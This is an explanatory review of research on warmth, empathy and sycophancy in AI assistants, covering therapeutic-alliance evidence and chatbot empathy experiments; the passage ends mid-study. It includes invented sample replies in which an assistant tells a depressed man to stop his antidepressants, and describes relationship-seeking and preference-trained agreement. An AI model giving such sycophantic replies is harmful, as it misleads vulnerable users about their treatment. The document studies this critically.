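# Is warmth in an AI assistant a capability, a risk factor, or both?

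## What warmth means and how it could help or harm

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, which produces text from statistical patterns in a vast amount of human writing. People use assistants for work and study, and also for health worries, relationship trouble, grief and company. Developers now shape the tone as well as the content of replies, and many assistants have a friendly, sympathetic manner, which researchers call warmth. Warmth might help an upset or embarrassed person take good advice, but it might also make bad advice easier to accept.

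Some products offer warmth as a setting. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a menu where users can set warmth to More, Default or Less. The sample answer to a request for job interview tips opens with "You've got this" when the user has chosen more warmth. With less warmth, it opens with "Preparation should include company research" and gives much the same advice. OpenAI presents the menu as a way to change tone without changing capabilities.

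### Warmth and competence

The term "warmth" comes from social psychology. According to Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007), in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, people who meet a stranger want to know whether the stranger means them well and can act on those intentions. Judgements of intent make up the dimension of warmth, which covers friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity, trustworthiness and morality. Judgements of ability make up competence, which covers intelligence, skill, creativity and efficacy. Psychologists call this the stereotype content model because it also sorts stereotypes about social groups. People judge warmth first and give it more weight. The evolutionary argument for this is that a stranger's intentions matter more to survival than their talents. Warmth also affects how people interpret competence. In Solomon Asch's classic 1946 contrast, which the paper cites, an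 intelligent person seems wise if warm and sly if cold.

People also judge machines by their warmth and competence, as McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023) argue in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*. So an assistant's warmth is the degree to which its wording leads people to infer friendly, caring intent. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) use nearly this definition in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, an experiment on fine-tuned models. The definition doesn't require the system to have intentions or feelings. Because it depends on what readers infer, researchers can measure warmth by asking people to rate replies.

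*Extracting the Evaluations of Stereotypes* divides warmth into sociability (being open and likeable) and morality (being honest and sincere). A friendly tone is direct evidence only of sociability, but readers may also infer honesty from it.

An invented case illustrates the distinctions. A man writes to an assistant that he has felt miserable for weeks. His doctor put him on an antidepressant ten days ago, and he feels no better. He says the tablets obviously don't work on him, so he is going to stop taking them. His belief is false, because antidepressants commonly take several weeks to show their effect, and ten days is too soon to tell whether they work for him. Here are four replies he might get.

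| | Corrects him | Agrees with him |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | "I'm so sorry, you sound worn out. Ten days is still very early, though. These tablets often need several weeks. Please don't stop on your own. Could you ring your doctor or pharmacist tomorrow?" | "I'm so sorry, you sound worn out. You know your own body, and if they haven't helped by now they're not going to. It makes sense to stop." |
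| **Cold** | "Ten days is too short to judge. These tablets often need several weeks. Do not stop without consulting a doctor or pharmacist." | "Correct. Tablets that have not worked after ten days will not work. Stop taking them." |

The two warm replies give opposite advice, and the two corrections give the same advice in different tones. Tone and agreement can therefore vary separately, at least in theory.

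### Empathy, relationship-seeking and human-likeness

Empathy is harder to define than warmth, because psychologists disagree about what it means. "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees," the psychologist Mark Davis says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* (2026). Still, many accounts distinguish three kinds, which *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026) sets out. Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person thinks or feels. Affective empathy is sharing the feeling, usually without losing track of whose feeling it is. Motivational empathy is concern for the other person and a wish to act on it. These do not always go together in people. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (Schaich Borg and Read, 2024) notes that some people struggle to work out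 what others know or believe but respond to their emotions quite appropriately, while other people show the reverse pattern.

The warm correction contains signs of all three kinds. It names the man's exhaustion, offers sorrow, and urges him to ring somebody who can help. Cuadra, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Empathy?*, prefer to write that chatbots "display" empathy rather than "express" it, because the root meaning of "express" is to get out what is already inside. The man's behaviour depends on perceived empathy, which is his judgement that the assistant understands and cares about his feelings, whether or not the system feels anything. Perceived empathy overlaps with warmth but is not identical to it. The cheerful interview tips are warm but respond to no feeling, while a dry reply that picks out exactly what is worrying someone may leave him feeling well understood.

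An assistant can also go further and act as if to build a bond. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, call this relationship-seeking behaviour. They include humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signals of investment in the user. Suppose the warm correction ended, "I was thinking about you all day. I get low too. Promise you'll come back and tell me how it went?" The medical advice would be just as sound, but the assistant would also be asking for a relationship. Cuadra and her co-authors distinguish between projecting empathy, when a chatbot responds to the user's emotion, and eliciting empathy, when it displays an emotion of its own and the user feels for it. Their example of eliciting empathy is Google Assistant, which answered a question about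 whether it felt lonely with "sometimes but I get through it."

Human-likeness is also distinct from warmth, since an animated character with a human face can be curt and a plain text box can be kind. *Loneliness to consumption intention* (2026) defines anthropomorphism as attributing human characteristics, motives and emotions to something that is not human. A face or talk of personal experience can prompt it, and *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (2026) treats these as external and internal human-likeness, respectively.

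### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with or affirming a user when the facts or the user's interests call for disagreement. Both agreeing replies are sycophantic, including the cold one.

In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a reply counts as sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. The user must have offered a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of himself; the reply must shift toward that cue; and the shift must damage what they call epistemic integrity, for instance by getting facts wrong, leaving a premise unexamined or dropping a caveat the user needed. The man supplies the cue when he declares that the tablets do not work. Both agreeing replies adopt his claim and mislead him about the medicine, so both meet the conditions. The warm correction acknowledges his misery and keeps the facts intact, so under these conditions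 it is ordinary empathy. If he had been right, agreeing with him would not have been sycophantic.

Agreement is also distinct from flattery. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats the two as separate behaviours, and *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes whether a model adopts the user's position (agreement) from how highly it rates the position or the person (praise). An assistant could tell the man that his question shows rare insight and then correct him.

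The boundary is least clear when the assistant goes along with a user's feelings. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, distinguish sycophancy about facts (informational), judgements (cognitive) and emotions (affective). If the man writes that nothing will ever help him, a reply that it does sound hopeless is sympathetic and contains no error about any medicine, but it could harm him. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) raises the broader worry that the qualities that make an AI feel warm and understanding may also make it sycophantic. The four replies cannot settle this, because they show only that a warm correction is possible. Tests on real models are needed to find out how often one appears.

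Du and colleagues add that people usually flatter others to get something. An AI system has no such motive. Its sycophancy comes from training data and design choices that favour agreement, so a developer can produce a sycophantic assistant without intending to.

### Effects and side effects

"Capability" usually means skill at a task, but a wider sense is more useful for a question about manner. Here it means a feature of an assistant that raises the chance of outcomes the user would endorse. A risk factor is a feature that makes harm more likely. What a user would endorse can differ from what he likes at the time. The man may well like the warm agreement best that night, but he would hardly endorse having abandoned a treatment that was about to work.

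One feature can be both a capability and a risk factor. Aspirin, for example, makes blood less likely to clot, which lowers the chance of a heart attack in some patients and raises the chance of serious bleeding. The balance depends on the dose and the patient. Warmth could work in the same way.

The patient's side of the comparison is vulnerability, or exposure to harm. The user brings some of it to the conversation. The man, for example, is depressed, alone with the decision and wrong about his tablets. An assistant can increase his vulnerability by encouraging him to stop taking them or drawing out private facts that could later hurt him. The distinction matters because a warm assistant may attract many vulnerable users without making any of them more vulnerable.

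Researchers have proposed two main routes from warmth to outcomes. One is self-disclosure, which here means telling the assistant personal or sensitive things about oneself. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) applies to chatbots the intimacy process model, a standard account of how closeness grows between people. In this model, someone reveals something personal, the listener's response makes them feel understood, validated and cared for, and the resulting closeness makes the next disclosure easier. After the warm correction, the man might add that he has also been taking St John's wort, a herbal remedy that can interact dangerously with antidepressants. That disclosure lets the assistant warn him, but it also leaves his diagnosis, prescription and state of mind in a company's records, where a data breach or a court order could expose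 them. Cao and colleagues' interviews with chatbot users suggest that this can happen without him mistaking the assistant for a person.

The other route runs through trust. People's trust in an AI system depends on whether it does its job and on whether it seems to mean well, in the account that *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2024) gives, and these are competence and warmth again. Trust should then raise reliance, which means acting on what the assistant advises or turning to it in the first place. Reliance goes wrong in two directions. Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. (Emotional dependence is something else: needing the assistant for comfort, with distress when it is unavailable.)

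Schaich Borg and Read describe how this route can help. When doctors on medical question forums answer too abruptly, some patients become too frightened or ashamed to look for further help. An empathic answer leaves them comfortable asking again and perhaps more willing to follow the advice. It could therefore support help-seeking, which means turning to a suitable source of help, especially other people or professional services. The same effect can also cause harm, because if a kind tone makes the man more likely to believe that he should keep taking his tablets, it can also make him more likely to believe that he should stop.

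A made-up example shows how warmth can help and harm at once. Suppose a hundred people each ask a cold assistant for advice. It is right 90 times, and people follow half of its advice, whether right or wrong, so 45 act on good advice and 5 on bad. A warm assistant is right only 85 times, but people follow 60 per cent of its advice, so 51 act on good advice and 9 on bad. With the warm assistant, six more people act on good advice and four more on bad. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a mistake does, which may be a great deal for questions about medicines. If the warm assistant had been as accurate as the cold one, 54 people would have acted on good advice and 6 on bad, a much better result. Researchers therefore need to measure how warmth affects both the accuracy of the replies and people's readiness to follow them.

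### How developers make a model warm

The simplest way to make an assistant warmer is with a system prompt, which contains instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A developer might tell the assistant to be kind and acknowledge users' feelings. The prompt takes little work to write and is easy to reverse, but its effect can vary with the model and the conversation, and a user's instructions may override it.

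Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on chosen examples. Ibrahim and colleagues took logs of real conversations and had a model rewrite each reply in a warmer style, instructing it to preserve the reply's meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five existing models on the rewritten replies. Developers use the term "persona training" for using such methods to shape an assistant's general manner.

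A model can also become warm through training on human preferences. People compare alternative replies, and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. If raters favour both kindness and hearing that they are right, training rewards the two together, and the model drifts toward the warm agreement in the four-reply example even though nobody asked for it.

The fourth method, the steering vector, is mainly a research tool. It is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activity, at a strength they choose, to increase or decrease one trait. Kirk and colleagues built one for relationship-seeking and applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, at five strengths from −1 (formal and distant) to +1 (sociable and bond-building), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. They compare this to varying the dose of a drug. A steering vector is also more likely than a prompt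 to keep its effect when participants tell the model to behave differently.

### Why experiments assign people at random

The effects of warmth are hard to establish because people choose their own chatbots. Smith and colleagues point out that some people download companion apps because they are lonely. Most studies in this area have also relied on small convenience samples or on people who already use the products.

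A warm chatbot could have no effect on loneliness and still have lonelier users than average. In a group of 1,000 people, 300 of them lonely, suppose 60 per cent of the lonely people choose the chatbot and 20 per cent of the others do. Of its 320 users, 180 (56 per cent) are lonely, compared with 120 (18 per cent) of the 680 people who did not choose it. Loneliness would be about three times as common among users, which could be misread as evidence that the chatbot isolates people. Loneliness is a confounder here, meaning that it influences both the choice of chatbot and the outcome, and so creates a correlation that the chatbot did not cause. Confounding could also hide a benefit, if the chatbot made its users less lonely than before but they were still lonelier than everybody else.

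Researchers can adjust for confounders they have thought of and measured, but randomisation also deals with the rest. When chance decides who gets the warm version, lonely, anxious and trusting people end up in both groups in roughly equal proportions, as do people with traits nobody thought to ask about. In a large enough trial, a later difference between the groups is very likely to come from the version they were assigned.

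If the warm version of an assistant also agrees with people more often, a trial that compares it with a cold version cannot show whether warmth or agreement influenced them. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to randomly assign people to all four combinations of warm or cold replies with more or less agreement.

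## Therapy research on the bond between client and helper

The strongest argument for calling warmth a capability comes from research on human therapists. Since the late 1970s, researchers have asked therapy clients to rate their relationship with their therapist, and clients who rate it highly tend to be doing better when treatment ends. If the relationship helps make therapy work, an assistant that seems friendly and caring may help people more than a cold one offering the same advice. This argument assumes that the relationship causes some of the improvement and that a warm tone in software can create the same kind of relationship.

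### Bond, goals and tasks

Psychologists call the working relationship between client and helper the therapeutic alliance. *The alliance in mental health care* (Wampold and Flückiger, 2023) defines it as agreement on the goals of treatment, agreement on the tasks, and a bond. The psychologist Edward Bordin proposed this definition in the 1970s and meant it to fit every school of therapy.

Suppose a woman dreads speaking in meetings. Her goal is to give the monthly report herself. The task, in a typical treatment, is to speak up on purpose in small meetings and see whether the disaster she expects happens. The bond lets her believe the therapist is on her side when the exercise frightens her. If she adored her therapist but thought the exercises pointless, the bond would be strong and the agreement on tasks weak.

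Researchers usually measure the alliance with a short questionnaire that the client fills in after a session, although therapists and outside observers sometimes do the rating. In the most widely used questionnaire, the Working Alliance Inventory, clients rate statements such as "My therapist and I respect each other", which concerns the bond, and "We agree on what is important for me to work on", which concerns goals. Other statements cover tasks, such as whether the client sees the point of what they are doing in therapy. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, counted 39 instruments in the studies they reviewed and noted that even the best-established ones share less than half of their variance.

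An alliance is also harder to identify in a transcript than a warm reply. An observer can mark one sentence as empathic, but Flückiger and colleagues explain that no single sentence is the alliance, because it develops over many exchanges.

### How strong the association is

The 2018 review is a meta-analysis that combines results from 295 independent samples, with more than 30,000 clients, into one estimate. The studies were published between 1978 and 2017, and each compared ratings of the alliance during treatment with how clients were doing at the end. The pooled correlation (r) was .278, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of .256 to .299. A correlation of 0 means two measures have no straight-line relationship, and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Only 2 per cent of the samples showed a negative correlation.

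Squaring .278 gives .077, so differences in the alliance statistically account for about 8 per cent of the variance in outcomes. The other 92 per cent reflects everything else, including how ill people were, what happened in their lives, and measurement error.

The binomial effect size display is a common way to picture a correlation. Imagine 200 clients, half with a good alliance and half with a poor one, and suppose that half of the 200 do well. The display adds half of the correlation, or 13.9 percentage points, to the success rate of the good-alliance group and subtracts it from that of the other group. About 64 of the 100 clients with a good alliance then do well, against 36 of the 100 with a poor one. These figures follow from a convention, not from counts of real clients. They also make the correlation look somewhat stronger than it is, because alliance and outcome are matters of degree.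 If both follow bell curves and each is split at its midpoint, the success rate in the half with better alliances is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation, and the figures become about 59 against 41.

The association holds across different treatments. It ranged from .20 in cognitive behavioural therapy to .28 in interpersonal therapy, and the differences between treatments could be due to chance. It was weaker among people with substance use disorders (.14) and eating disorders (.15). Results varied between studies much more than chance would explain, so .278 is an average over settings where the alliance seems to matter a good deal and others where it hardly matters.

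The correlation between alliance ratings and final outcome also depends on timing. It was .22 for ratings from the first five sessions and .30 for ratings from the last few. Measures taken close together usually correlate more strongly, but clients who are nearly well by the last sessions may also view their therapist more favorably because they have improved.

### Whether the alliance causes improvement

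So far this is only an association. To settle by experiment whether it is causal, researchers would have to randomly assign some clients to a bad relationship with their therapist. That would be unethical, and it may not be possible, since a relationship depends on both people in it. Researchers have had to test rival explanations instead.

Some clients may be easier to help. Someone who is only mildly ill and good with people may both like the therapist and recover. In 66 of the studies in the meta-analysis, researchers calculated the correlation before and after adjusting for factors such as clients' initial condition and early progress. It fell from .25 to .22, a difference that could be due to chance. This is reassuring, but only about the confounders that researchers measured.

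Early improvement is a more serious alternative explanation. A client who starts sleeping again after two sessions has good reason to think well of the therapist. Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020) examined this in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, using session-by-session records of 5,350 patients from 17 studies in nine countries. They applied the same statistical model to every data set and covered only the first seven sessions.

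The analysis tested whether a patient's symptoms were lower than usual after a session in which that patient had rated the alliance higher than usual. Most alliance studies instead test whether clients with better alliances do better than other clients. Comparing patients with themselves removes every stable difference between people, such as an agreeable personality or a supportive family.

The effect ran in both directions. When patients rated the alliance one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) above their own average, their symptoms at the next session were .065 standard deviations lower than the model otherwise predicted. When their symptoms were one standard deviation above average at the start of a session, their rating of the alliance at the end of it was .148 lower. The second figure is more than twice as large, but it covers about fifty minutes and the first covers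 about a week, so we can't conclude that symptoms affect the alliance more than the reverse.

Flückiger and colleagues describe an upward spiral, in which feeling better improves the alliance and a better alliance is followed by fewer symptoms. The alliance predicted the next session's symptoms more weakly in patients with severe symptoms, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes a good relationship will help these patients most.

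Comparing patients with themselves does not rule out the effects of temporary events. A new job, for example, could improve a patient's view of both the therapist and life in general. The same patient also filled in both questionnaires, so a good mood could affect both sets of answers. *Therapeutic alliance, motivation for change, and mental distress as psychological correlates*, on webcam treatment for internet use disorders, also raises the possibility that the widely used Helping Alliance Questionnaire measures symptom improvement as well as the alliance.

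If the correlation between alliance and outcome came entirely from clients, it should not matter much which therapist they saw. Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship*, pooled 827 effect sizes from 152 studies and used the number of patients per therapist as an indicator of the range of therapists in each study. Fifty patients who see fifty therapists, for example, experience a wider range than fifty who share two. The strength of the correlation varied with this ratio, even after the researchers controlled for rater, questionnaire and study design. *Psychotherapy Works*, an overview of the field, reports that some therapists build better alliances than others and that those therapists also get somewhat better results on average.

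That makes it harder to attribute everything to agreeable clients. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the relationship, because a therapist who is good at forming alliances may also be good at choosing exercises or spotting what is wrong.

*The Therapeutic Alliance in Digital Mental Health Interventions for Serious Mental Illnesses* cites research on people with psychosis in which attending more sessions helped only when the alliance was strong. This suggests that the alliance may be needed for treatment to work, so a good relationship without treatment might achieve little.

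Overall, the evidence fits a modest causal effect of the bond on outcomes better than no effect. This effect is probably smaller than the 8 per cent figure suggests, because some of the correlation comes from clients' improvement raising ratings of the bond.

### Where empathy comes in

For an assistant, the important question is how much the alliance depends on seeming to understand and care. *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy* (2018) pooled 53 studies. The alliance correlated at .50 with perceptions of the therapist's empathy and at .59 with perceptions of genuineness, although only 13 studies measured genuineness.

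A correlation of .50 between empathy and alliance is high for psychology and supports the idea that warmth matters to the relationship, but it means the two share only a quarter of their variance. Even that may be an overestimate because, according to the meta-analysis, the two overlap considerably when the same person rates both. A client who thinks "she really gets me" will probably rate both highly.

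These studies compared therapists with each other, so all the clients were getting professional treatment, but the quality of the relationship varied. The findings are therefore most relevant to adding warmth to competent help. They give no reason to expect that warmth would make up for bad advice.

### Alliances with software

The 2018 meta-analysis included a separate set of 23 samples, with 1,178 clients who had therapy over the internet, by email, by video or by phone. The correlation between alliance and outcome was .275, almost exactly the same as in person. But the search for studies ended in 2017, before today's AI assistants existed, so this is evidence about remote therapy more than about a new kind of helper.

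*Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?* (Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 studies of chatbots and other data-driven tools. Sixteen dealt with goals, eight with tasks and twelve with the bond. In one of the randomised trials reviewed, students who used a chatbot for depression gave higher alliance ratings than students who got a self-help book. Users of Wysa, a mental health chatbot, reported bonds comparable to those in face-to-face therapy. Agreement on goals was sometimes rather one-sided because the chatbot set them at the outset.

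The review gives a cautious yes to the question in its title and proposes a definition of the alliance that covers goals, tasks and bond, but also user engagement and whatever helps or hinders the outcome. This is too broad to be much use in testing whether the alliance improves outcomes, because anything that improved them would count as part of the alliance. The review also found no long-term studies, and most of the research relied on users' self-reports.

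*The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) followed users for longer, asking 26 students in New Zealand to use Wysa for two weeks and another chatbot, Woebot, for two weeks, in random order. Both chatbots ran mainly on scripted paths at the time. Students saved screenshots of moments that moved or annoyed them and discussed them in weekly interviews. Eighteen described a bond or a "light bond" with at least one of the chatbots. "I actually kind of missed it," one student said after giving up Woebot. The other eight felt no bond with either, and some students who felt none called the chatbots just a tool, or a stranger.

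Students expected a chatbot to be caring, but this was only one of six themes. They also cared about whether its advice worked, whether they could type freely, and who steered the conversation. Woebot tended to choose the topic. One student felt "very disregarded because I didn't have a choice", while another said Woebot's lead helped them stay focused. Wysa left more to the user, which suited people with something to say but frustrated a student who did not know how to start. Much of this concerns tasks, and a kinder tone would not have fixed it.

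The study shows that people can feel attached to quite simple software, but it cannot show that the attachment helped them. The students may also have been unusually open to feeling attached, since they had volunteered to try mental health chatbots and then answered questions about the relationship every week.

Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues (2026), in *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention*, did relate the alliance to a later outcome. They studied CanRelax, an app that teaches relaxation and mindfulness to adults with cancer. Its scripted chatbot, Lumy, coaches them weekly. The designers wanted a strong bond, so Lumy expresses empathy, remembers nicknames and celebrates achievements. Users rated the alliance at week 4 and reported their anxiety and depression at week 10. The analysis includes the 117 of 277 people who supplied all the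 data and adjusts for initial distress, sex, age and expectations of the app.

| Part of the alliance | Average rating (1 to 5) | Correlation with distress at week 10 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 2.79 | −.20 | −.37 to −.01 |
| Goal | 3.46 | −.19 | −.37 to −.01 |
| Bond | 4.04 | −.10 | −.27 to .09 |
| Total | 3.43 | −.18 | −.35 to .00 |

A negative correlation here means that people with a better alliance had less distress later. The correlation for the total alliance score, −.18, corresponds to about 3 per cent of the variance, though the paper reports about 5. Bond got the highest ratings but had the weakest link with distress. Users were fond of Lumy but less convinced by the exercises, and their confidence in the exercises seems to have mattered more.

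The study does not establish that tasks and goals matter more than the bond, because the three intervals overlap almost entirely. Many users rated the bond at or near the maximum, so the scores varied little, which makes a correlation harder to detect. The questionnaire's bond items also referred to Lumy, while the task and goal items referred to the app. The researchers measured the alliance only once, four weeks in, when some users may already have been feeling better and rated the app higher as a result. Still, Schläpfer and colleagues cite earlier studies of online programmes with the same pattern, so it is a reasonable hypothesis that tasks and goals matter more.

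A Swedish trial comes closer to an experiment on the alliance. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, enrolled 263 adults in a nine-week study of online therapy. In four of the six groups, participants received written feedback on their homework about once a week. The researchers randomized whether a human or an AI model wrote the feedback and whether participants were told the truth about who wrote it. A psychologist checked every AI message before it was sent and changed none of them.

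Before treatment, people found the therapy more credible when they imagined a human giving the feedback. But whether a human or an AI wrote the feedback, and which one people believed wrote it, made no detectable difference to their alliance ratings or symptoms. The researchers stopped the trial early, at 263 of a planned 480 people, so they could have missed a modest difference, and they did not establish that AI feedback is as good as human feedback. In an exploratory analysis, a stronger alliance predicted fewer symptoms later, but symptoms did not predict the later alliance. In the pooled records of 5,350 patients, by contrast, each predicted the other. The pooled analysis deserves more weight because it is far larger and compares patients with themselves.

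The trial suggests that people can form something like an alliance around a well-structured treatment even when software writes the messages. It does not show what warmth contributes, because the researchers told the model to match the style of human therapists and did not test a cold version for comparison.

### Feeling supported and getting better

Some researchers think this line of work measures the wrong thing. Mahat-Shamir, Payes and Kagan (2026), in *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change*, distinguish between feeling heard, a temporary reduction in symptoms, and a lasting change in how people see themselves and others. They accept that chatbots can provide the first two, and trials do report modest reductions in symptoms, but they doubt that chatbots currently produce lasting change.

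Their reason is that a chatbot mostly does what they call structured mirroring. Someone writes that their mother is declining and they can't cope. The chatbot answers that this sounds painful, says the person seems both worried for her and afraid of what her decline means for them, and asks which part feels hardest. This can calm people and help them put their thoughts in order, but everything in the reply comes from the person's account. A therapist sees the client from outside and can notice what the client cannot, an advantage the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin called a "surplus of seeing".

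This argument is theoretical, and Mahat-Shamir and colleagues say that the long-term effects of chatbots remain an open empirical question. They also admit that much human therapy aims only to reduce symptoms. The evidence for the alliance in human therapy has the same limitation, because many of the outcomes in the 2018 meta-analysis were scores on depression scales and symptom checklists. Reducing symptoms is worthwhile, and anyone who dismisses those outcomes as superficial would also have to dismiss much of the evidence for the human alliance.

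The claim about mirroring also fits some replies better than others. The warm correction gave the man with the antidepressants a fact missing from his own account, that ten days was too soon to judge, whereas the warm agreement repeated his view in kinder words. The objection is therefore stronger against sycophancy than against warmth. Its most useful point is that a user's report of feeling supported is no evidence that the user is getting better. Lumy's bond ratings, for example, were high but only weakly linked to later distress.

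Good therapists also do things that require more than a friendly tone. They confront clients who keep avoiding a problem, set limits on what they will do and when, and end treatment when a client can manage without it. In treatment for social anxiety, therapists ask people to enter the situations they fear, while a companion who only wanted them to feel comfortable would let them stay at home.

Flückiger and colleagues give an example from the fifth session of a treatment for anxiety. The client says that the therapist is the expert and that he trusts him. The therapist thanks him, but says that they need a common understanding of how to proceed. The client then calls the diary he is supposed to keep "damned silly stuff". The therapist agrees that it is hard work but keeps discussing it, and eventually asks whether the client's wife is reading it. The client is unsure whether he should discuss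 it with her. The therapist is warm throughout, and his warmth helps him find an obstacle he would have missed if he had simply excused the client from the diary.

The paper advises therapists that agreeing on goals and tasks does not mean automatically accepting the client's, and that a strong alliance often comes out of negotiation. A questionnaire can miss that negotiation because it records whether people feel they agree, not how they came to agree. The man who wanted to stop his tablets would probably have given the assistant that endorsed his plan excellent marks for bond, goals and tasks.

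## Single-session experiments on feeling understood and disclosing

Researchers can easily assign people to a cold chatbot, whereas assigning therapy clients to a cold therapist would be unethical. Many have run experiments in which people read a reply or chat for a few minutes, then say how it felt. These experiments can show whether a warm style makes people feel understood and whether they reveal more as a result. A single session can't show whether either effect lasts.

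### Ratings of written replies

The simplest design compares written answers and involves no live conversation. Researchers collect questions patients have asked and the answers doctors or nurses gave, then have a chatbot answer the same questions. Raters score all the answers for empathy without knowing who wrote them.

Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024, nearly all of this kind. In 13, AI got significantly higher empathy ratings. The two exceptions involved dermatologists. The pooled advantage for AI was 0.87 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), or about two points on a ten-point scale. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen AI reply would outscore a randomly chosen human one about 73 per cent of the time. *Impact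 of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found a similar advantage of 1.02 standard deviations for replies written with AI involvement, but it pooled only four studies and their results varied widely.

The raters were usually doctors, medical students or people standing in for patients, rather than the patients who had asked the questions. Fourteen of the 15 studies used an unvalidated measure of empathy, often a single question such as "How empathetic or friendly is the response?" Four studies took their material from Reddit, where strangers answer health questions for free, which is a poor test of how empathic a doctor can be with a patient. In one of these, raters judged 45 per cent of ChatGPT's replies empathic and 5 per cent of the physicians'. The length of replies may also affect the ratings. In a study of plastic surgery questions,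 ChatGPT's full replies beat those of the surgeons and their staff, but its brief replies had no clear advantage.

Thornton (2026), in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, attributes AI's high scores to averaging. When hundreds of people guess an animal's weight, their errors tend to cancel out, so the average is closer than most of the individual guesses. A language model has learned from a vast number of people consoling one another, so its replies resemble an average of human sympathy without the clumsy parts.

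The wording of AI replies fits this account. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) sorted empathic language into ten tactics, such as validating a feeling or paraphrasing what the person said. They compared 3,265 replies from six models with 1,290 from people. One sequence of tactics matched between 83 and 90 per cent of the models' replies, while people's replies varied more.

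A rater who sees one reply to each problem has no chance to get tired of the template, but someone who brings a new worry to the same assistant every evening might. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which ChatGPT often repeated its empathic phrases. Still, the template is a reason for AI's success, not evidence against it. Counsellors also learn standard ways to acknowledge a feeling, and a familiar phrase can comfort someone. The ratings are good evidence that models can write text that strangers recognise as sympathetic, but not that the person with the problem felt better or did anything differently, so they provide little evidence about a helpful relationship.

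### The effect of an AI label

In many of the rating studies, researchers didn't tell raters that some replies came from a machine, but users of an assistant normally know they are talking to one. Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Empathy*, reviewed research on how much this knowledge matters. They found that people rate AI text as more empathic than human text, but rate a text as less empathic when they think AI wrote it. The review covered 23 studies, according to APS Observer's *Teaching*, a column for psychology teachers, and AI text was rated more empathic even than writing by people trained to give support, such as crisis line responders.

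Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, measured the effect of the label alone in nine experiments with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation of their own and received a reply. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers attributed some to a human. Participants found the supposedly human replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. They gave lower ratings if they suspected that the "human" had used AI. Because they were rating replies to their own situations, the objection to outside raters doesn't apply.

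The gap came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. This is plausible, since a reader can accept that a program understands why redundancy is frightening but will find it harder to believe that the program is sad about it. The Association for Psychological Science article on AI and empathy offers another explanation. People value the time and energy a friend gives up to listen, as well as what the friend says, and a chatbot makes no such sacrifice.

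Telling people that a reply came from an AI can roughly cancel out the benefit of its better wording. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did. When the researchers labelled both accurately, people felt equally heard by either. This is the most relevant comparison for an assistant that discloses it is an AI.

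The label may also matter less in happier conversations. Folk, Yu and Dunn (2024), in *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, had 801 people share good news with a supportive or less supportive partner, whom they believed to be either a chatbot or a human. How they felt afterwards depended on the partner's style, but not on whether they believed it was a chatbot or a human.

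People who rate AI empathy highly may still prefer to receive empathy from a human. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) points out that in most experiments researchers decide who gets empathy from a machine, while in ordinary life people decide for themselves. When the study gave participants a choice, they tended to choose a human. Rubin and colleagues found the same preference among people seeking emotional engagement. This choice assumes that a willing human is available, which is often not the case late at night.

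### Closeness after a conversation

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, studied something closer to getting to know a person than reading one sympathetic reply. They adapted the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering questions about themselves, for 492 university students in Germany. Some students got small talk, and others got deeper questions, such as what their most treasured memory was or what they valued most in a friendship.

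The students thought they were typing to a partner in real time, but the researchers had collected the partner's answers beforehand, either from real students or from PaLM 2, a Google model they had told to invent six student characters. After eight questions, each participant rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles with increasing overlap.

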